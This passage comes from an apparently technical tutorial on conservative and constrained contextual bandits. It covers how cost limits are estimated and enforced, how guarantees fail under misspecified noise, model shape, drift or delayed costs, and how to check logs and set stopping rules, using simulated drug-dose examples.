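*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the extra regret from keeping the limit comes from having to estimate the reserve. In a simulation without contexts, a learner that could check the true reserve had almost the same regret as ordinary UCB. The same learner had much higher regret when it had to estimate the reserve with confidence bounds.

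Their algorithm, CLUCB2, changes two things. (Kazerouni and colleagues had used the same name for their version with an unknown baseline.) First, it estimates the expected total reward so far from the rewards the learner received, rather than from a model of each action's reward. After m rounds, the error in this estimate is of order √m. The error in the model-based estimate can be of order √(dm), which is ten times as large with d = 100 features. The algorithm then needs the model only to predict the next reward.

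Second, CLUCB2 considers actions other than the baseline and the one UCB would choose. If the reserve is too small for UCB's choice, the algorithm looks for other actions that pass the test and takes the one with the highest upper bound on reward, provided that bound is above the baseline's reward. Such an action may add to the reserve while giving the learner new information. In one set of experiments, the learner took such an action in 39% of the first 5,000 rounds.

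Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 problems with ten actions, a million rounds and α = 0.05, and reported results for the one where their method had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the new estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice of actions alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. With 100 features, the smallest reduction was 38%, nearly all from the wider choice of actions. In a test on ratings of jokes, their method had less than half the regret of CLUCB. They proved better constants for the regret but could not prove a better rate.

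Checking the limit less often also helps. If a manager looks at revenue only after every 100 visitors, the learner can count on credit from visitors who haven't arrived yet. In the web-page example, it could show the new page to the first ten visitors at once. Even if all ten earned nothing, showing the old page to the other 90 would bring in 45, which is exactly 90% of the usual 50. With checks far enough apart, the limit may add nothing to the regret bound. But if the manager can check without warning, the learner has to meet the limit after every visitor.

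### Conservative bandits with neural networks

CLUCB needs a confidence interval for every action, which is hard to compute for a neural network. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) uses only the network's predictions and a bound on their total error. It minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward, and the learner's total cost must stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's.

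Their first algorithm, C-SquareCB, explores by *inverse gap weighting*. It finds the action with the lowest predicted cost and gives every other action a probability of

1 / (K + γ × gap),

where the gap is how much worse that action's prediction is and γ controls exploration. With five actions and γ = 100, an action that seems worse by 0.02 gets a probability of 14%, and one that seems worse by 0.20 gets 4%. The best-looking action gets the rest. The learner draws an action and takes it only if the predicted total cost plus a safety margin is within the limit. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

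The margin after m exploratory rounds is

16√( m(E + ln(4/δ)) ),

where E, which is at least 1, bounds how much more squared error the predictions have than those of the best model in the class. At δ = 0.01, the margin is therefore at least 42 after a single exploratory round. If each baseline round adds 0.05 to the reserve, the learner has to wait for roughly 850 of them before its second try. On real-world data, the paper's algorithms nonetheless performed better than earlier conservative methods while meeting the limit.

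With a neural network, E and the bound on baseline rounds both grow with the logarithm of the run's length, whereas the bound on baseline rounds was constant in the linear case. The regret is of order √(KT) + K/α, apart from logarithmic factors. A second algorithm, C-FastCB, has a regret bound with the best policy's total loss in place of T in the first term, which is a large improvement when that loss is close to zero.

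A percentage limit on cost becomes very strict when the baseline's cost is already low. Suppose α = 0.1 and a new action could have a cost of 1. If the baseline's cost is 0.50 per round, the bandit must play the baseline for nine rounds before it can try the new action once. If the baseline's cost is 0.02, each baseline round adds only 0.002 of slack under the limit, and one try requires 489 baseline rounds.

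### A price that rises with overspending

The learner can also explore first and correct any overspending later. Liu and colleagues do this with a multiplier, which acts as a price on cost. For a single limit, the learner keeps a running account Q, which starts at zero. In each round it takes the action with the highest value of

(upper bound on reward) − (Q/V) × (cost − τ),

and then updates the account to

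Q ← max(0, Q + cost − τ + ε).

The multiplier is Q/V, where V grows with the square root of the number of rounds so far. The weight on cost rises when the bandit goes over the limit and falls when it stays under.

This example uses subgroup 2 of the simulated drug trial, with a limit of 0.35, and assumes for simplicity that the learner knows each dose's mean efficacy and toxicity. The penalty weight on toxicity starts at zero, so the learner first chooses dose 6, the most effective and most toxic. It switches to dose 5 once the weight passes 1/3, and to dose 4 once it passes 0.4. With ε = 0, each use of dose 5 adds 0.10 to the running total of toxicity above the limit, and each use of dose 4 subtracts 0.15. The weight therefore settles near 0.4, and the learner gives dose 5 to 60% of patients and dose 4 to the rest, which is the best plan under an average limit.

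The term ε makes the learner behave as if the limit were τ − ε. With ε = 0.05, dose 5 adds 0.15 to the account and dose 4 removes 0.10, so the learner now gives dose 5 to 40% of patients and dose 4 to 60%. Average toxicity falls to 0.30, and the treatment works for 54% of patients instead of 56%.

Liu and colleagues let ε shrink over time so that the loss of reward shrinks too. Suppose that some policy has an average cost at least s below the limit. For one limit, they set

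ε = √(6/t) and V = s√(2t/3)

in round t. The account is at least the total overspending plus the sum of all the values of ε so far, so the overspending is at most Q minus that sum. The sum grows like 4.9√t. The expected value of Q is at most a constant plus 4V/s, which is about 3.3√t. The difference eventually becomes negative, so the expected total is below the limit from then on.

The exact bound on the net violation after t rounds is

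max( 0, (48/s) ln(16/s) + 24/s² + 30/s + 8 − √t ).

The time this bound takes to reach zero depends only on s, not on the length of the run, but it can be very long. For s = 0.2, the net violation may be as high as about 1,800 early on, and the bound doesn't reach zero until round 3.3 million. For s = 0.1, it takes about 26 million rounds. Part of the difficulty is that the tightened limit is very strict at first. Until round 150, ε is larger than 0.2, so there may be no policy that can meet the limit.

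This result also assumes that the learner sees what every action would cost in the current round before it chooses. That may be true of posted prices but not of toxic reactions. If costs are linear and the learner observes them only after choosing, the time until the net violation reaches zero is of order (d²/s⁴) ln²T, which grows slowly with the length of the run. With five features, s = 0.2 and a million rounds, this expression is about 3 million, longer than the run, even without its constant.

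The method requires s, or a lower estimate of it, but not the policy that achieves it. A company without a proven safe action could therefore use the method if it was confident that some policy would meet the limit.

In practice, the correction can be much faster than the bound. Liu and colleagues used hospital data to simulate assigning patients to wards to avoid readmissions within 30 days, with limits on ward capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In one representative run of 10,000 patients, the net violations reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 patients. The simulation used a smaller ε than the theorem prescribes for even a single limit.

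In a second test, the algorithm had lower regret than OPB on a problem with four actions, whose costs were 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. This test is less informative because the limit was 0.5, so neither method could break it.

### When later caution no longer counts

When the limit applies to a running total, later caution can offset earlier harm. Suppose that early mistakes led the learner to give dose 6 to 60 patients, causing 15 more toxic reactions than the limit allows. The learner could bring the net total back to zero by giving the next 45 patients dose 1, which works for only 10% of them. But the first group would be no better off, and most of the second would have received a dose that didn't work.

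Pandit and colleagues remove the running account in an algorithm published in November 2026. Like C-SquareCB, it explores by inverse gap weighting, but it ranks actions by

(predicted loss) + μ × (predicted cost),

where the loss is what the learner wants to minimize. In each round, it looks for the smallest μ between 0 and 2/s at which the policy's predicted average cost is within the limit. It finds this value by repeatedly halving the range. If the predicted cost jumps from above the limit to below it at some value of μ, the learner mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the predicted cost equals the limit.

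The weight μ depends only on the current predictions. After the 60 patients on dose 6, a learner with corrected estimates would go straight to the mixture of doses 4 and 5, apart from some exploration. It would not give later patients weaker doses to make up for the mistake, and it could not use a long cautious period to justify a stronger dose.

A policy can then exceed the limit only if the cost prediction is wrong or μ has reached its maximum. In the first case, the excess is no larger than the prediction error. If the squared errors add up to at most U over the run, the errors add up to at most √(TU). In the second case, the proof uses the reward bound to bound the excess. The summed excess of the policies is therefore at most of order √(KTE), where E now bounds the total squared error of the predictions, apart from a term for the failure probability. The regret bound is of the same order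 divided by s.

This guarantee is weaker in one sense than Liu and colleagues' guarantee of zero, because the summed excess can keep growing. But it bounds a quantity that later caution cannot reduce. With five actions, s = 0.2, E = 5 and a failure probability of 0.01, the full bound is about 81,000 for a million rounds, or 0.08 per round. For 10,000 rounds it is about 8,100, or 0.81 per round, which is too large to be useful. The evidence for shorter runs therefore comes from the drone and building simulations described earlier.

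Regret can also hide violations, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best feasible one and cancel out losses in other rounds. Pandit and colleagues show that a policy can gain at most 1/s in reward for each unit of excess cost. The regret summed over only the rounds with a loss is therefore at most the ordinary regret plus the total excess cost divided by s.

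## How the guarantees fail and how to check them

Most of the guarantees so far hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ accounts for unlucky data but not for false assumptions. If costs vary more than the user assumed, or have risen since the learner collected its data, the bounds may miss the true cost far more often than δ allows. The strict rule permits only cleared actions, but some of those would then be infeasible.

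### A safe average with unsafe outcomes

Suppose a full dose has a mean cost of 0.20 and the limit is 0.30. The dose is within the limit if only the mean cost has to meet it. For a limit on realized cost, Dragazis and Pacchiano add the margin κ√(2 ln(1/q)) described earlier, where κ is the noise bound and q is the tolerated share of overruns. If this margin is 0.15, the total is 0.35, which exceeds the limit. The patient can still have 0.30/0.35, or 86%, of the full dose.

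At q = 0.05, a margin of 0.15 gives κ = 0.061. If the noise were normal with that standard deviation, the full dose would exceed the limit for 5.1% of patients, slightly more than the 5% allowed. Without knowing the shape of the noise, the user can be sure only that the share is at most 26%.

The same condition gives a first dose for a learner with no data and no known safe action. If contexts have a length of at most L and the cost weights a length of at most S, the mean cost at full strength cannot exceed LS. Any strength up to

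τ / (κ√(2 ln(1/q)) + LS)

therefore meets the limit with probability at least 1 − q. With the limit and margin above and LS = 1, the first patient can have 26% of a full dose.

Dragazis and Pacchiano tested their algorithm on synthetic data, with 10,000 rounds per run, five random seeds and limits from 0.1 to 1.0. It exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds at every setting. A method that controls only the expected cost exceeded it in 23.9% of rounds at the lowest limit and 13.2% at the highest. Both shares are below one half, probably because the contexts were random and even a full dose had a mean cost well under the limit in many rounds. The second method worked as designed, so the gap measures the difference between the two kinds of limit.

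When this problem occurs, the average cost in the log is within the limit, but many individual costs are above it. The user should calculate the share of costs above the limit separately for each dose, because an overall share can hide strong doses whose effects vary widely.

### Noise larger than the user assumed

The confidence intervals scale with R, the assumed size of the noise. For costs between 0 and 1, R = ½ is always large enough. R can be too small for costs with no natural maximum, such as money, temperature or waiting time, or if the user lowers it to get narrower intervals. When the true noise is twice the assumed noise, a bound meant to fail at most 1% of the time may fail up to 32% of the time. If the noise is normal, the same bound's actual failure rate rises from 0.1% to 6.5%.

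*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* demonstrates the effect with heavy-tailed noise that grows with the setting under test. A standard safe method explored faster than the paper's method but broke the safety limit, while the paper's method stayed within it. The test was severe because the standard method assumed noise of 0.00001, and the actual noise at a setting of 0.5 had a scale of 0.1.

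To fix this, the paper proposes drawing many samples from a model of the noise and using the largest as the bound for that round. With its settings and a single measured quantity, this takes 71 samples in round 1 and 158 in round 100. The noise may still have up to a 10% chance of exceeding the bound in any one round, which is a loose guarantee for a medical limit. The method also requires a noise model, and if that model is wrong, the original problem returns.

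A user can test κ by comparing observed costs with predictions once the estimates have settled. If κ is large enough, the average squared error should be no more than about κ², and no more than about 2.2% of errors should be larger than 3κ. Larger figures mean κ is too small or the cost model is wrong. After raising κ, the user has to recalculate every interval, because some actions judged safe from the data may no longer qualify.

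### A cost model with the wrong shape

More data can make this failure worse. Suppose a drug has a mean cost of 0.05 at half a dose and 0.50 at a full dose, and the limit is 0.30. All 230 records in the log are of half doses. A straight line through zero, fitted to these records, predicts a cost of 0.10 for the full dose. With the simple half-width for δ = 0.01, the upper bound is 0.30, so the strict rule allows the full dose even though its mean cost is 0.20 over the limit. With ten times as many records, the upper bound falls to 0.16, even further below the true mean of 0.50.

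Smaller departures from a straight line can also leave a permanent error. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a regret bound for rewards that differ from a linear model by up to ε. The bound includes a term of order ε√d·T, so the average loss per round may not fall to zero, however long the run.

For costs, the learner can widen its intervals. If each of n past costs is off the line by up to ε, the ridge estimate for features x shifts by at most ε√n‖x‖, and the action's own cost may be off by another ε. The half-width should therefore be

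β‖x‖ + ε√n‖x‖ + ε.

In the earlier example with 100 full doses of drug A and three of drug B, setting ε = 0.02 raises the half-width from 0.31 to 0.35 for A and from 1.58 to 1.70 for B. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) similarly adds a multiple of ε to the test that eliminates an action. But the user has to supply ε.

Gaussian-process methods need a comparable number, an upper limit on the function's *norm*, which measures how sharply the cost can vary. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, show that too small a value produces intervals that miss the true function and can lead to unsafe trials. A very large value can leave the learner with nothing further that it may safely explore, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

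Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from data. They generate many random functions that fit the results so far, compute their norms, and use a value near the top of the range. Their guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which nobody can verify when the true function is unknown.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, remove the norm from the safety check. Their method, LoSBO, relies on a slope limit and a noise bound. Engineers can often get the slope limit from physics or detailed simulations. In the example with half doses, the upper bound at half a dose is 0.15, so a slope limit of 0.9 per full dose permits at most 0.5 + 0.15/0.9 = 0.67 of a full dose. If the true cost rises in a straight line between the two doses, it is 0.20 at 0.67 of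 a full dose, well within the safety limit.

If the model assumes the wrong shape for the relation between dose and harm, its errors follow a pattern. For instance, it may predict too little harm at strong doses and too much at weak ones, even though the errors average zero. Confounded starting records can cause a similar mismatch between old and new results. Until the user has found the cause, the learner should not move far beyond the doses it has already tried.

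Narrow intervals leave less room for such errors. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, found that when designers tune UCB for the lowest expected regret, even a slightly wrong model can make regret grow much faster than the theory predicts. More exploration makes the algorithm more robust. With a cost limit, though, wider cost intervals help only the strict rule, because they make the permissive rule keep infeasible actions for longer.

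### Costs that change during the run

A long record of safe results can delay the response to a new danger. Suppose the limit is 0.30 and an action's mean cost is 0.12 for 5,000 rounds, then jumps to 0.40. If the observed averages match the true means, a learner that weights all its data equally will keep allowing the action for about 7,300 more rounds.

The learner can instead discount old data. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) multiplies the weight of past results by 0.997 for each new request, which gives a memory of roughly 333 requests. With this discount, the learner in the example would stop using the action after about 190 rounds. But the half-width of its confidence interval at δ = 0.01 never falls below 0.06, even if it uses the same action in every round, so an action whose cost is within 0.06 of the limit cannot stay cleared for long.

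ParetoBandit sends user requests to one of three language models, subject to a limit on average spending. In the paper's test, the price of the most expensive model fell almost to zero after 608 requests and returned to normal after another 608. With the tightest budget, average spending as a multiple of the limit was:

| Method | Normal prices | Price cut | Prices restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory, fixed penalty on cost | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
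| Discounting, fixed penalty on cost | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| Discounting, penalty that rises with overspending | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Discounting alone made overspending much worse. It widens the reward intervals of models the learner has not used recently, so the learner tries expensive models more often. The adjustable penalty corrects this, although Taberner-Miller has no proof for the combination. With full memory and the loosest budget, the learner spent more than three times the limit both before and after the price cut, although full memory looks adequate in this table.

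If the user knows the total amount of change, C, Stradi and colleagues' method widens the interval for an action tried N times by C/N + C/T, where T is the number of rounds. Their bound on the summed excess also grows with C. With five actions and a million rounds, each unit of C adds about 75 to the bound. If one action's cost is 0.1 higher for 1,000 rounds, C is 100 and the bound rises by 7,500. If the cost rises by 0.1 halfway through and stays there, C is 50,000 and the bound rises by 3.75 million, which is more than the largest possible excess. The guarantee is useful for temporary disturbances but not for permanent changes.

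*Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) allows the contexts and the size of the noise to drift, and requires each action to earn almost as much as a baseline. The paper proves that the expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. In 128 simulated runs, its algorithm soon stopped breaking the limit, while four methods that ignore drift kept breaking it. Those methods also ignore the baseline limit and the users' different preferences, so drift may explain only part of the difference. The proof assumes that mean rewards stay fixed, so it would not cover a treatment that gradually becomes less effective.

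To detect drift, the user can predict each new block of results from older data alone. Errors that keep the same sign for several blocks suggest that costs have changed. The learner should then return to the safe action and rebuild its estimates from recent results.

### Costs that arrive late

Suppose 200 patients in subgroup 2 of the simulated trial receive dose 5 at a steady rate over 30 days. The dose causes toxic reactions in 45% of them, and each reaction is equally likely to appear at any time in the 30 days after treatment. If the database records "no reaction" until one occurs, it shows about 45 reactions on day 30, although 90 will eventually occur. The observed rate is 0.225 and its upper bound at δ = 0.01 is 0.33. The strict rule therefore clears the dose under a limit of 0.35.

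The learner should count only patients whose 30 days are over, whether or not they had a reaction. If it also counted patients who reacted early but left out those still within their 30 days without a reaction, the dose would look more dangerous than it is. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* studies an extreme case in which the delay is proportional to the loss, so the worst results arrive last.

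When the delay is unrelated to the cost, the bounds remain valid but the learner reacts late. In an earlier example, the permissive rule needed 231 patients to rule out dose 5. If each result arrives 50 patients late, about 50 more people receive that dose. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) proves that delay increases the sum of the interval widths by a term proportional to the delay. In the linear model, that sum limits the permissive rule's summed excess, so delay should add a similar term to that limit.

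Delay also increases the regret from staying close to a safe baseline. In *Prudent-Banker* (2026), the regret is of order √(T/p) + √(D/p), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds, p is the smallest probability that the baseline gives to any action, and D is the sum of all delays. The paper proves that no safe algorithm can achieve a better rate. With 10,000 rounds, p = 0.1 and every result 100 rounds late, the two terms are about 316 and 3,162, so most of the regret comes from the delay.

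ParetoBandit stores the context of each request, so a result that arrives hours later still updates the right estimate. As another precaution, the user can limit the number of unfinished trials of an undecided action. If the limit is ten, at most ten patients on a dose are still waiting for their results when the data rule it out.

### A failure probability that covers too little

A setting called δ may apply to a single bound, a round, a limit or the whole run. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's paper, δ is the tolerance q for overruns in each round, while a separate δ′ covers errors in the estimates. The combined guarantee for the estimates holds with probability 1 − 3δ′, so a δ′ of 0.05 gives 85% rather than 95%.

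A less obvious mistake is to recalculate an ordinary 99% bound after every result. Over a long enough run, that bound will almost certainly fail at least once, unless the cost never varies. The union bound described earlier prevents this, but it has to cover every limit as well as every round and action. Stradi and colleagues therefore include ln(TKm/δ) in their intervals for T rounds, K actions and m limits. With 10,000 rounds, five actions and δ = 0.01, going from one limit to three widens the intervals by less than 4%.

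When the length of the run is unknown, the user can give round t a share of 6/(π²t²), as *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* does for its noise bounds. These shares add up to 1 over infinitely many rounds. Round 1 gets 61% of the total and round 100 gets 0.006%.

Some software has no valid failure probability. Fiedler and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type methods replaced the theoretical width of the confidence intervals with a convenient constant, usually two standard deviations. This removes the safety guarantee, and in their experiments the true function often fell outside the resulting intervals, even in fairly easy problems.

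This mistake usually doesn't show up in a log before a bound fails, so the user has to check the formula in the code. The number of learners also matters. If a company runs one in each of 100 markets at δ = 0.01, the guarantees allow one failed run on average.

### Harms too large for any trial

Some harms are so large that later good results cannot make up for them. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0 and provides no information. Following the policy earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount.

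The guarantees assume that the policy is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that its mean reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between any two situations. The mean loss in a situation at distance r from the familiar one is therefore less than Lr. They also assume that situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and that the learner knows the size of the noise, the length of the run and L.

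If the average distance is infinite, some reward function gives infinite expected regret to any learner that always follows the policy in the first round. If every situation in a run of T rounds is at distance T, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, because the policy might earn 1 in every situation or lose LT − 1 on every use. A learner that never tries the policy loses T in the first case, and one that tries it once loses almost LT in the second.

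Their algorithm therefore abstains in any situation much farther away than ln T. It divides the nearer region into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the upper confidence bound on its reward there, including an allowance for variation within the cube, falls below zero. With n features, the expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

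where σ measures the noise. The second term is the price of abstaining in distant situations. For any fixed distribution, the total grows more slowly than T.

With two features, L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the trusted region has a radius of 9.2, and one use of the policy inside it has a mean loss of at most about 9.4. The regret bound is much less useful because, ignoring constants, its first term is smaller than T only in runs longer than about 24 million rounds with one feature, or about 10²⁰ with two.

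The algorithm is also less cautious than its purpose suggests. Inside the trusted region it works like the permissive rule, using the policy until the data show that it is harmful. Because the radius grows with ln T, a longer run allows a larger single loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any given loss stops being catastrophic in a long enough run. That assumption may be reasonable for a company's finances, but a patient's death is no more acceptable in a longer study. A user who can name the largest acceptable mean loss from one trial, h, should fix the radius at h/L and accept losing the reward available outside it.

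Abstaining also has to be harmless. A doctor who withholds treatment from a seriously ill patient, for example, has no such option.

### Simulating with known costs

The user knows every true cost only in a simulation, so simulation should come before any live run. For each simulated run, the user records whether every bound contained the true cost in every round. The share of correct bounds can be misleading. If 100 runs each use 7,200 bounds, and 30 of those runs have ten failures each, 99.96% of the bounds are correct but 30% of the runs have failed.

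The simulated costs should come from a different kind of model than the learner's estimates. In a test on battery data, Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated that model as the truth. This is a reasonable way to measure regret, but it doesn't test what happens when costs are not linear. A better test adds a bend to the cost curve, then separately doubles the noise, raises costs halfway through and delays the results. The user can then see how large each change must be before violations become common.

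Simulations also need enough runs to reveal rare failures. Fan and Glynn prove that UCB algorithms with the lowest expected regret have a small but significant chance of extremely high regret, so an average over ten or twenty runs can miss the worst cases. The user should look at the worst runs as well as the average.

### Counting by period and group

In a live run, the log shows what happened to each patient but not whether the dose was feasible. The user can still compare the rate of harm with the limit, separately for each period and each group of contexts. Here are invented rates of toxic reactions with a limit of 0.30:

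| Quarter | Group A (900 patients) | Group B (100 patients) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.204 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.212 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.230 |

The overall rate stays well below the limit while the risk for group B doubles. With δ = 0.01 divided among the eight combinations of group and quarter, the half-width for 100 patients is 0.18. The lower bound for group B in the last quarter is therefore 0.32, so the group's average risk was over the limit. The third quarter's rate of 0.41 is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to lower group B's doses while more results come in.

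### What zero violations can show

Suppose that the log records every overrun and shows none in n rounds. If each round independently has an overrun with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the data still allow at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Rounds without an overrun | Highest rate still allowed | 3/n |
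|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If a trial of 400 patients has no overruns, the true overrun rate could still be as high as one in 133, at 95% confidence. If only 20 of those patients are in a particular group, the rate for that group could be as high as 14%. By the same calculation, the user needs about 300 simulation runs without a failure to show at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail.

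### When to stop

The user should set the stopping rule before the run, when there is no pressure to explain away bad results. For example, if the tolerance for overruns is 5%, the user could check after every 100 rounds and stop if that block had 12 or more overruns. If the true rate is 5%, the chance of stopping by mistake is 0.4% per block and at most 4.3% over ten blocks. If the true rate is 15%, the chance of stopping after the first block is about 84%.

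Counting overruns ignores their severity, so a second rule should stop the run after any single outcome above a stated level of harm. When either rule stops the run, the learner returns to the safe action, and the user checks the noise, the cost model, drift and delays before restarting. Harm from earlier actions may still appear after the stop. If 50 patients are still waiting for results and the true overrun rate is 15%, seven or eight more overruns would be expected.
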